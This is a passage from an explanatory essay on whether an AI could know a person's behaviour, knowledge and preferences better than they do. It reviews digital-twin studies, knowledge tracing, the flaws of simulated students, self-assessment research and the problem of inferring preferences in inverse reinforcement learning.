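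A correlation across people ignores errors that are the same for everyone. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their digital twins answer 3 and 5, the order and the gap are right, but each answer is a point too high. Such answers can identify the more anxious of two employees, but not how anxious either one is. An AI that knows Ruth well should do well on both measures and clearly beat a guess based on what most people say.

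### Why personal data helped in one study and hardly at all in the other

Different calculation methods don't fully explain the gap between Park's and Peng's results. Park's team also calculated correlations across people for survey questions with ordered answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Twins based on both interviews and surveys averaged 0.64, far above Peng's 0.197, although Park's method differs slightly because it corrects for the small number of possible answers.

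The difference is probably not mainly due to Opus 5.5 being a stronger model than GPT-4.1. In Park's study, the older GPT-4o also improved from 56.2 per cent with demographics to 68.3 per cent with interviews and surveys. Peng's team tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results from GPT-4.1.

A more likely explanation is that Park's questions resembled the data given to the twins more closely than Peng's did. Park's twins predicted one answer in a survey of social attitudes from the person's other answers to the same survey, or from an interview that covered politics, religion and family. The researchers removed questions that nearly repeated ones from the interview, but the topics still overlapped. Peng's twins had to use personality tests and puzzles to predict answers to questions about hiring algorithms or luxury goods. Someone's views on one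 moral question are a good guide to her views on another, but may be little help in predicting whether she would trust a computer to read her job application.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo et al., 2025) tested this more directly. The study collected 54 people's views on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, partly through conversations with a chatbot. Participants also said how their opinions would change in new circumstances, for example if camera operators kept footage for only two days and looked at it only after a problem. AI models received part of what each person had said and had to predict these answers.

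GPT-4o's predictions were right 63.1 per cent of the time when it had the person's comments on the same topic, but only 44.6 per cent when it had their comments on a different topic. Random guessing scored 43.1 per cent. Knowing someone's views on cameras therefore barely helped the model predict their views on housing. An AI that knew someone as a person, rather than just their opinions on certain topics, should be able to use what it learned from one part of their life to predict another.

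### Changes of mind and unusual people

The best model in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 68.6 per cent of its predictions about new circumstances right. Always giving the most common answer scored 58.2 per cent. People who answered again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 85.7 per cent of the time, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 people. Li and colleagues counted answers as correct if they were off by up to two points on a ten-point scale, so these figures aren't comparable with Park's.

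The models' main mistake was predicting that people would not change their minds. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether someone's opinion would change, but 89 per cent of the time about the direction of the change. Giving the models more of the conversation hardly affected the accuracy of these predictions.

The models did worst at predicting what would make someone feel differently, which would be a serious weakness in a system that advised Ruth about her job. Her friends and her employer mostly want to know what would change how she feels. Anyone who has worked with her for a year could guess that she'll feel on Thursday roughly as she felt on Wednesday.

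*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a panel of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. The models used people's answers from before 2023 to predict what the same people said later. One test covered 500 people's answers to questions on subjects such as health, family, work and politics. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of the answers when given no information about the people. Gemini 3 Flash did best. It matched 51.5 per cent when given background facts such as age and income, and about two percentage points more, 53.6 per cent, when also given a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers.

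Those earlier answers came from one-off surveys on other topics, which may be why they helped so little. The panel repeats its main questions regularly, but the test left out the obvious baseline of predicting that each person would give the same answer as last year.

Jia and colleagues found that the models predicted people who gave common answers most accurately and people who gave unusual answers least accurately. This weakness is expected in a model that relies on data about other people, and it matters because an outsider would need real knowledge of an unusual person to predict their answers.

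Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Other people may be harder to predict because their answers change more, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models understood some people better. In Park's study, people's consistency also varied with education. The best- and worst-predicted education groups differed by 2.7 points in the accuracy of the twins with interviews and surveys, and by 3.5 points in people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

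Of these four studies, only Park's tested one of the strongest models of late 2026. It shows that better models can help with some questions and not others. With the same interviews and surveys, accuracy on the attitude survey rose from 68.3 per cent for GPT-4o to 72.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. In the money games, twins built from the interviews had an error of 0.284 with GPT-4o and 0.285 with Opus 5.5. The strongest models might do better than those in the Peng, Li and Jia studies, but the game results are a reason not to assume they would do better at everything.

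### Predicting how a life will turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes. It used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth, most of them in families with unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables covering the years from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, which were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, a parent had lost a job, or a parent had taken part in job training. The organisers already had the age-15 data and withheld some of it to score the predictions.

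They scored each team by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best score was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning methods were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that the organisers had chosen beforehand.

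The teams used the machine-learning methods of the time, not today's language models, and had only a few thousand families to learn from. But the method may not have been the main limitation. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives were so hard to predict. One reason was that important things had happened after the children were nine. Another was that the surveys had never asked about some of the things that mattered, so a better model would have lacked the same information.

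Nobody asked the families for forecasts, so the results don't show that people predict their own futures better than a computer does. A nine-year-old's guess about her grades at fifteen might have been even worse than the computer's. Ruth's forecast for June covers a few months instead of six years, so both she and an observer would probably do better than the teams did.

### Why beating test–retest agreement wouldn't be enough

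Three of the figures in this section compare a model's score with how consistently people answer the same questions. A model can score above this consistency, which Li and colleagues call the human ceiling, but a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that the model knows people better than they know themselves.

Suppose someone asks Ruth every Friday whether she would rather have a pay rise or a shorter commute. Her preference is weak, so she says "commute" 80 per cent of the time and "pay" the other 20 per cent, depending on the sort of week she has had. If we pick two Fridays at random, the chance that she gives the same answer on both is

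0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Ruth's test–retest agreement is therefore 68 per cent. Somebody who knows only that she usually answers "commute" can predict that answer every time and be right 80 per cent of the time, which is 12 percentage points higher than her agreement with herself. Ruth also knows her usual answer, so she could score 80 per cent in the same way if we asked her to *predict* her answers instead of just giving them.

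Test–retest agreement is lower because chance affects both of the answers it compares, while someone making a prediction can always choose the more likely answer. A perfect simulation of Ruth would say "pay" as often as she does, but not on the same Fridays, so a single run would match her only 68 per cent of the time. That is less accurate than always guessing her more common answer. To match that guess's accuracy, the owner would have to run the simulation many times and predict whichever answer came up most often.

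We can roughly estimate the highest possible accuracy in Park's study. If every question had two possible answers and everyone were equally undecided about all of them, an agreement of 79.5 per cent would mean that people gave their usual answer about 88 per cent of the time, so a perfect forecaster could get 88 per cent right. This is only an approximation, because the real questions often have more than two answers and people are surer of some than of others. But a model that scored 82 per cent would have exceeded people's consistency while still having more to learn about them.

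A score below test–retest agreement is more informative. If a model predicts 72.8 per cent of a person's answers correctly and the person repeats 79.5 per cent of them when asked again, anyone who had her earlier answers could do better than the model by copying them. This comparison still doesn't measure how well she can predict herself.

Survey scores have the same limit as the Facebook comparison. Ruth's own answer counts as the truth, so a model can match it but can't be more accurate than she is. To show that a model knows better than Ruth does, researchers need something other than her answer to check both of them against.

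### A fair contest between a person and an AI

A fair test would compare predictions about Ruth with what she later does. Ruth and the AI would each write down the chance that she will do certain things in the next three months, such as apply for another job, miss a pension payment, go swimming at least once a week or argue with her manager. Someone would then find out what happened from records or witnesses instead of asking her.

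The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the chance the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Ruth says there is a 95 per cent chance that she will have resigned by June, the AI says 15 per cent, and she stays, she gets 0.90 and the AI gets 0.02. The test would need dozens of events for each of several hundred people. Neither forecaster should see the other's predictions, since Ruth might act differently if she knew what the AI expected.

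The choice of events could decide whether Ruth or the AI wins. People overestimate how generous they will be, so a test with many questions about giving to charity would favour the AI. Ruth would easily win a test about private plans, such as whether she will phone her sister on Sunday. Researchers would have to choose the events before they knew who was good at predicting them, and report the results for each kind separately. They should also include a forecaster who knows only how often people in general do these things. If that forecaster also beats Ruth, the AI's win may show that she is too optimistic rather than that the AI has learned much about her.

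It would also help to run the AI twice, once with Ruth's forecasts and once without. If her forecasts make the AI more accurate, she knows something that its data don't contain. That could be true even if the AI predicts better than she does without seeing her forecasts.

None of the four studies of digital twins asked people to forecast their own behaviour and compared those forecasts with the model's. Park's team came closest when they scored the twins' predictions against what people said two weeks later, but the people only answered the questions again and did not predict their own answers.

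Two older experiments compared people's expectations with an outside measure, although neither used modern AI. In 2010 Matthew Nock and colleagues tested 157 patients who had come to a psychiatric emergency department. The patients sorted words on a computer, and the researchers measured whether they were quicker when words about death shared a category with words about themselves. The test predicted who would attempt suicide in the next six months better than the patients or their clinicians did. But patients may have had reasons to hide what they expected to do, such as not wanting doctors to keep them in hospital, so the test did not necessarily predict better than their private expectations.

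The other experiment, by Emily Falk and colleagues, also appeared in 2010. Twenty people had their brains scanned while they looked at messages about sunscreen, and also reported their attitudes and intentions. Activity in one part of the brain explained about 23 per cent of the variation in how much their sunscreen use changed over the following week, beyond what their attitudes and intentions explained. The sample was very small, and participants reported their own sunscreen use. The result is still interesting because people had little reason to lie about sunscreen, so the scanner may have picked up something they hadn't noticed about themselves. The scans added to what people said, much as friends' ratings add to people's own when researchers predict everyday behaviour.

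## Can an AI know better than a person what that person knows?

A test on the pension rules can measure how well Ruth understands her pension, but there is no such independent standard for her answers to an opinion survey. Before taking a test of twenty questions, she can estimate how many she will get right, and an AI can make its own estimate. This makes knowledge the clearest case for comparing a person's estimate of herself with an AI's.

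An outsider also has an obvious advantage here, because a false belief feels just like a true one to the person who holds it. Suppose Ruth thinks she can draw her pension at 55, but the minimum age is 57. Anyone who knows the rules can tell that she is wrong as soon as she says it, even if they know hardly anything about her. An AI that knew Ruth well could predict which questions she would get wrong before she answered them.

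### How well people judge what they know

In 1991 Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky tested judgements of learning, which are people's predictions of what they will remember. Students studied pairs of words and predicted which ones they would recall. The predictions were scored on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Those made straight after studying a pair scored 0.38, and those made after a short delay scored 0.90. After a delay, a student can check whether she still remembers a word, but straight after studying, even the words she will soon forget are fresh in her mind.

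People are worse at predicting how a method of study will affect them. In an experiment published in 2008, Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger taught 40 Swahili words to four groups of students, using a different method for each group. All four groups expected to remember about half the words a week later. The two groups that had kept taking tests on words they had already learned remembered about 80 per cent, and the other two remembered about a third.

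People also tend to be overconfident about difficult questions. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues reported in 1977, people who said they were certain of an answer were wrong about one time in five. To find the questions on which Ruth is confidently wrong, an AI would have to predict her confidence as well as her answers. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues had 121 people forecast share prices. Simple models correctly predicted whether a person's confidence in a forecast would be high or low in 67 per cent of cases, compared with about half for guessing.

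People find it harder to judge what they understand than what they remember. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller when they asked about simple facts such as the capitals of countries. Ruth could find the gaps in her understanding of her pension by trying to explain it to a colleague.

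The best-known claim about self-assessment is the Dunning–Kruger effect, that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored ahead of only 12 per cent of people but placed themselves ahead of 62 per cent. The top quarter slightly underrated themselves.

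Critics point out that this pattern can appear even if low scorers judge themselves as accurately as everyone else. Suppose 100 people have no idea how they did, and each guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 13th percentile, will overrate themselves by an average of 52 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underrate themselves by 23. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski analysed data from 929 people who had rated their own intelligence and taken a test, using methods that avoid this problem. They found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. But Rachel Jansen and colleagues tested thousands of people on grammar and logic, and concluded in 2021 that low scorers were somewhat worse at telling which of their answers were right. So the effect may be real but much smaller than it looks in the original graphs.

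A percentile is also a poor measure of self-knowledge, because Ruth can't estimate hers without knowing how well other people do. People assess themselves more accurately when the questions are more specific. Iyengar (2026), in *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course*, compared what students reported with what they could show in an oral exam. They could demonstrate 98.1 per cent of the 11,093 programming tasks they reported as done. By contrast, *Exploring Higher Education Competencies through Spreadsheet Self-Assessment and Time* (2024) found only a weak correlation between students' test results and their ratings of their own spreadsheet skills from 0 to 100. The subjects and students differ, but someone who has written a working program has good evidence that she can do it, while a rating of 70 out of 100 doesn't correspond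 to any particular ability.

### Estimating mastery from answers

Tutoring software uses a method called knowledge tracing to estimate what a student has mastered. In the classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and each answer is imperfect evidence of mastery because she may slip and get a question wrong despite having the skill, or guess correctly without it.

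Imagine that Ruth is learning to work out what her pension would lose if she left her job early. Before she answers a question, the software puts the chance that she has mastered this, m, at 0.4. The chance of a slip, s, is 0.1 and the chance of a lucky guess, g, is 0.2. If she answers correctly, the new estimate is

m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g] = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

In other words, of 100 people like Ruth, 40 have the skill and 36 of them answer correctly. Another 12 lack the skill but guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 people who answer correctly have the skill.

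The software then allows for the possibility that she learned something from the question. If someone without the skill has a 0.1 chance of acquiring it each time, the estimate rises to

0.75 + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.775

After a wrong answer, the same two steps would have lowered it from 0.4 to about 0.17.

The software calculates the chance that she will answer the next question correctly as the chance that she has the skill and doesn't slip, plus the chance that she lacks it and guesses correctly. That is 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.2, or about 0.74. Newer systems make the same kind of prediction, but replace these formulas with neural networks that learn from the answers of thousands of students.

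A high estimate doesn't guarantee that the student will remember the skill. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) notes that the Bayesian method tends to overestimate how well students will do on a later test after they have practised until they appear to have mastered the skill. This is probably because students stop practising once the estimate is high enough, and some reach that point through a few lucky answers. Averaging the estimates from the whole period of practice predicted the later test results better than the last estimate alone.

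### Do these systems beat the student?

*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge-tracing models to language models on data from an online learning platform. Each system was given a student's first ten answers, then predicted whether she would get each of the next 40 questions right. For each prediction, it had access to her answers to the earlier questions.

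| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predicting a right answer | 66.5% |
| Three knowledge-tracing models | 71.8–72.8% |
| Llama-1B, fine-tuned on other students' answers | 71.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% |

The best system was only about six percentage points better than a rule that ignores the student. Most of the researchers work for Eedi, an education company, and they built one of the three knowledge-tracing models tested. But the other two, both established models, did almost as well.

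*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) reports a similar result for four larger language models without fine-tuning. The models correctly predicted whether a student would get a question right 52.3 to 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for always predicting that the student would. Neither comparison included the strongest models of 2026, which might do better. Language models may also do better with more information. *HISE-KT* (2025) gave a language model data about related students and questions, and claims that it outperformed ordinary knowledge-tracing networks on four datasets.

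Figures like these usually come from testing a system on new students from the same group and period as the ones it learned from. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how well the system would predict next year's students, which is what a school would want it for.

Slips and guesses also limit the accuracy of any forecast. In Ruth's example, even a forecast based on certain knowledge of whether she had the skill would be wrong for one answer in ten if she had it, and one in five if she didn't. So a system that predicts 73 per cent of answers correctly may estimate a student's mastery better than that figure suggests.

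Like the studies of digital twins, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study didn't ask people to predict their own answers, and Iyengar didn't compare students' reports with a model's. In 1986 Thomas Nelson and colleagues did compare people's predictions about themselves with an outside estimate, though without any AI. They asked people general-knowledge questions. When people couldn't recall an answer, they rated how likely they were to recognise it later. The share of other people who knew the answer was a better predictor of later recognition than their own ratings.

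That result favours the outsider, but only for questions whose answers Ruth has already tried and failed to remember. The outsider may also need to know little about her, since a table of how hard each question is for other people was enough. On the programming tasks, an outsider could have done only slightly better than the students, who were wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks they reported.

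### Models that can't pretend not to know

An accurate copy of Ruth's brain would make her mistakes about pensions automatically, but a language model playing her has to make them deliberately, even though it may have learned the correct rules. Peng and colleagues compared people with their digital twins in 19 studies and found that the twins were very bad at reproducing the people's mistakes. They call this problem hyper-rationality.

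In one study, the AI twins of 400 people reproduced the people's average opinion of charges such as resort fees and balance transfer fees, but not their ignorance of what the fees were for. When asked to pick the correct definition of each fee from four options, the people got 51.75 per cent right and the twins got 99.88 per cent. Because the twins were nearly always right, they could match their humans on only about half the questions. When asked to rate how fair the fees were from 1 to 7, the people gave an average of 3.28 and the twins 3.27.

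Other studies in the project showed the same tendency:

| Behaviour | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to make a rough estimate from limited information | 59.4% | 99.9% |
| Drawing a company's data together into an explanation, not just summarising it | 71.5% | 99.8% |
| Knowing that Netflix bases recommendations on past viewing | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| Rating things on Netflix to influence later recommendations | 54.3% | 99.5% |

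The twins had been instructed to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". Each twin also had its human's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive abilities, which gave some evidence of what that person found difficult.

The twins showed some human biases, but not always the ones the people showed. A default effect is a tendency to stick with whichever option you get if you do nothing. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment about organ donation, but the people in this study didn't. In a less familiar experiment about green energy, only the people showed the effect. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins were repeating published results from their training data. The team also counts the absence of a compromise effect, a tendency to prefer the middle option, as a failing of the twins, but the people didn't show that effect either in the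 team's own results.

Balog and Bakken (2026) ran a larger test with children's reading in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, using over 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11. They told six language models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". In the half of the data used for comparison, real pupils got 68.7 per cent right, while the models got between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent. The more capable models were generally less realistic. Random guessing got only 37.8 per cent right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

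Balog and Bakken then limited what the models could remember. A model picked out at most four facts from a text, lost access to the text, and had to answer from those facts alone. This reduced the gap between Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's score and the pupils' average from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. But the questions the model found hard were often not the ones pupils found hard. The correlation in question difficulty between the model and pupils was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. The test also covered only imitating pupils in general, and imitating one particular child would be harder.

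In tutoring, a simulated student has to make the mistakes that follow from a specific misconception. A child who believes that 0.35 is larger than 0.7 because 35 is larger than 7 will get some decimal comparisons wrong and others right, for the same reason. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that earlier work has shown language models can produce the wrong answers that go with a given misconception, and proposes the stricter test of whether the misconception stays stable during a conversation. A real child may keep the belief after the teacher's first hint, until she sees both numbers on a ruler, so a simulated child that drops it at the first hint was only producing wrong answers and not simulating the belief behind them.

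*StudentSim* (2026) calls the general difficulty a "competence paradox", in which a model's reasoning ability and habit of being helpful override the instruction to know less. It also cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and inconsistent. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated young learners for signs of knowledge the learners shouldn't have. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that designers should specify exactly which concepts and strategies the simulated student can use at each moment, and which misconceptions she has. That seems right, but to make a copy of Ruth, somebody would first have to find out what she doesn't know.

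An AI can still predict what a person doesn't know. Knowledge-tracing software never pretends to be the student, so it doesn't have to suppress what it knows. Asking a language model to predict a student's answers, rather than to answer as the student, may also avoid this problem, though it can introduce others. In the comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, most language models asked to predict answers did worse than a baseline that assumed the student was always right.

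### Knowledge that a person can't report

So far, knowing something has meant being able to answer questions about it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that "we can know more than we can tell", and called the knowledge we can't put into words tacit. Ruth often senses that an invoice is wrong before she can say why, and she is usually right. An AI might predict which invoices she will query without knowing how she spots them. For example, it might rely on the supplier's name while she relies on the layout of the figures.

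It could find out by changing one feature of an invoice at a time, as the simulation's owner did with the job offers. An outsider can discover how an expert does something even when the expert describes it wrongly. Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes reported in 2010 that people who are good at catching a ball often give a wrong account of how their gaze moves as they run to catch it. Someone who filmed their eyes would know more accurately than they do how their gaze moves.

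But knowing how a skill works is different from having the skill. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. A physicist can describe exactly how cyclists keep their balance without being able to ride a bicycle. Similarly, an AI could know more than Ruth does about how she spots errors, yet be unable to spot them itself. An AI that could spot them would share her ability, but it wouldn't necessarily know how hers works.

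People sometimes can't recall a memory they still have. In 1966 Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had students learn lists of words in categories such as animals or vehicles. The students recalled many more words when they later saw the category names, so the missing words had still been in memory. An AI with an old email in which Ruth opted out of a pension scheme knows something about her past that she has forgotten, but it can't tell from the email whether her brain still holds any memory of the decision.

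The AI could show Ruth the email and ask whether she remembers, but her answer might not be reliable. In the 1990s Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of events from their childhood, including a made-up one about getting lost in a shopping centre. About a quarter came to believe fully or partly that the invented event had happened. Ruth might similarly "remember" opting out because the email convinces her that she did.

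A better test comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s. He found that he could relearn a list faster than he had first learned it, even when he could no longer recall it. The time saved is evidence of a memory that doesn't depend on a feeling of remembering. If Ruth once studied the pension rules and has forgotten them, she may relearn them faster than equally difficult rules she has never seen. If an AI could predict more accurately than Ruth which rules she would relearn quickly, it would know better than she does what remains in her memory.

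## Can an AI know better than a person what that person wants?

Ruth's brother Martin bets on football and says he wants to stop. Most Saturdays he opens a betting app and loses money he needs for the rent. On Sunday he regrets it and deletes the app.

His stated preference is what he says he wants, which is to stop. His revealed preference is what his choices suggest he wants, which on a Saturday is to bet. His considered preference is what he would want after informed reflection, for instance if he had added up ten years of losses and knew how dull his Saturdays would be without a bet. He might then want to stop altogether, or to carry on with a limit of £10 a week.

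Whether an AI could know better than Martin what he wants depends on what we mean by "wants". If his words are the standard, an AI can predict them but can't be more accurate than he is. If his choices are the standard, the AI will probably be more accurate, because his betting records predict what he will do next Saturday better than his promises do. But then it knows only what he will *do*. An AI might also know his considered preference better than he does, since he has never done the reflecting and may be wrong about what he would conclude. But it is hard to say what would show that the AI was right.

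Martin's choices aren't consistent either. Deleting the app is a choice, and so is joining a self-exclusion scheme, which requires betting companies to refuse his money. An observer will conclude that he wants to gamble or that he wants to stop, depending on whether they look only at Saturdays or only at Sundays.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

AI researchers have tried to build systems that infer what people want from what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer what somebody wants from their behaviour alone, however much of it we observe.

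They describe a person with three things. The policy, π, is a complete list of what he would do in every situation. The reward function, R, is his goal, written as a score for each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever gets him from the goal to the actions, including all his skill, biases and lapses. A goal and a planner together explain his behaviour if

p(R) = π

For any goal, there is a planner that turns it into exactly what Martin does, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce π.

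Less trivial explanations fit too. Suppose we look at just two situations. On Saturday, with the app open, Martin can bet or not, and he bets. On Sunday, he can delete the app or keep it, and he deletes it. Not betting and keeping the app both score 0.

| Explanation | Score for betting | Score for deleting the app | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | +1 | Takes the higher score |
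| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 | −1 | Takes the lower score |
| Biased, with the goal he says he has | −1 | +1 | Takes the higher score, after adding 2 to betting while the app is open |

All three explanations predict what he does, but each implies a different way to help him. If he is rational, a friend should leave him alone on both days. If he is anti-rational, the friend should stop him from betting and from deleting the app. If he is biased, the friend should stop him from betting and help him delete the app.

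When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce π. The rational one needs little more than an instruction to give a score of 1 to whatever π does, and the anti-rational one adds a couple of minus signs. The biased explanation must also specify how strongly the app tempts Martin, when it does so, and how this differs from his other weaknesses. That takes one extra phrase in a table with two situations, but it would take a great deal more for a whole life. So a preference for simplicity favours the rational and anti-rational explanations over the biased one, even though nobody believes them.

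Simplicity also can't distinguish the biased explanation from its mirror image, in which Martin wants to lose his money but his planner reverses every goal before acting on it. If −p is the planner that treats any goal as p would treat its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such mirror images are about equally simple in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, based on how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

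A helper who has no idea which goal is right could make a serious mistake. According to a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, whatever the helper does, there is some possible goal by which that action is at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make.

### What has to be assumed

The theorem already assumes the observer knows π perfectly, so a perfect simulation of Martin can't remove the ambiguity if it is used only to see what he does. Its owner could run a million Saturdays with different odds or a broken phone, but each result would already be in π.

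The owner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. These can't be learned from observation alone. Ruth relies on them whenever she thinks about her brother, and it never occurs to her that he might be anti-rational. People often agree in such judgements, so they must share many of these assumptions.

One could assume that people choose what they judge to be best. The economist Paul Samuelson built his theory of revealed preference on this assumption, and in 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy extended it to addiction. They argued that an addict may have considered the future harm and still prefer to continue. On this view, Martin is willing to accept his losses.

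A milder assumption, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, is that people make random mistakes, so that the chance of an action grows with its value V:

P(action) ∝ e^V

Suppose Martin bets on 45 Saturdays out of 50. The odds that he bets are nine to one, so by the formula betting is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to him than not betting. This inference works if his mistakes are random. But if betting is itself a mistake, he makes it almost every week, and the formula counts it as a strong desire.

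Owain Evans and colleagues instead assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the next hour, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. If a man on a diet buys a doughnut whenever he passes the shop, but often takes a longer route to avoid it, the detour suggests that he doesn't want to be someone who buys them. Martin's decision to delete the app is the same kind of evidence. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took a similar view of addiction in 2004, arguing that cues in the environment can trigger choices that are mistakes by the addict's own standards.

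Examining a person's internal reasoning may also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even stronger, and she stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but somebody who could read her reasoning could tell them apart by checking whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

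So a brain emulation might settle what a behavioural model can't, as long as its owner knew which states represented the cards and which represented Bob. The owner would also have to decide which states count as wanting. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that craving and pleasure depend on partly separate brain systems, and that addiction can increase craving without increasing pleasure. If a scan showed a strong craving for Saturday's bet and little enjoyment of it, the owner would still have to decide whether the craving was what Martin wanted or was keeping him from what he wanted.

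Believing what Martin says is the obvious remedy and a reasonable one, but it is also a normative assumption, and it needs refining. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Martin's account also changes between Saturday, when he calls the bet harmless fun, and Sunday.

Economists like Becker and economists like Bernheim can agree on every fact about what addicts do and still disagree about what addicts want. The theorem matters more for this dispute than for the theory that Martin is anti-rational, which nobody has to refute in practice. Even an AI that could predict Martin perfectly would have to take a side in the dispute to say what he wants.

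### Preferences that people form when asked

So far we have supposed that Martin has a definite preference and that the difficulty is finding it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on that with experiments on bets. In one pair, which they used in a Las Vegas casino with gamblers who were playing for their own money, the bets were:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
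- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people a safer bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. Many people chose the safer bet, but when asked to price both, the same people often gave the long shot the higher price. If they simply wanted one bet more, their choices and prices should have favored the same one. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that setting a price in chips draws attention to the number of chips on offer, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect would disappear under careful conditions, but it persisted.

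Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one. An experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, also suggests this. The last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods, although some later experiments of this kind found much weaker effects.

If Martin has no preference between two bets until someone asks, then neither he nor an AI can know his preference beforehand. The AI could still know that he would choose the safer bet if asked to pick one, but put a higher price on the long shot if asked what each is worth. That is more than Martin knows, and it would be valuable to a salesman. But if the AI then said that he *really* prefers the long shot, it would only be favouring the question about price over the question about choice.

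People construct preferences mostly when a choice is unfamiliar or hard to compare with others. Ruth wanted her daughter to do well before anybody asked her about it, and Martin has wanted to stop for years, however anyone puts the question. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people choosing between homes could say fairly accurately what mattered to them.

A simulation would help distinguish the two kinds of preference. Its owner could ask the copy the same question in five hundred ways, always from the same starting point, and see whether the answer held. If it did, Martin would already have a preference to discover. If it changed with the wording, he would still have to make up his mind, which is how people ordinarily come to know what they intend, on Moran's account of self-knowledge.

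### What a better-informed Martin would want

Some philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what he would want for himself if he knew more. In 1986, Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and makes no errors in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory because Lonnie-Plus is advising Lonnie, not choosing for himself.

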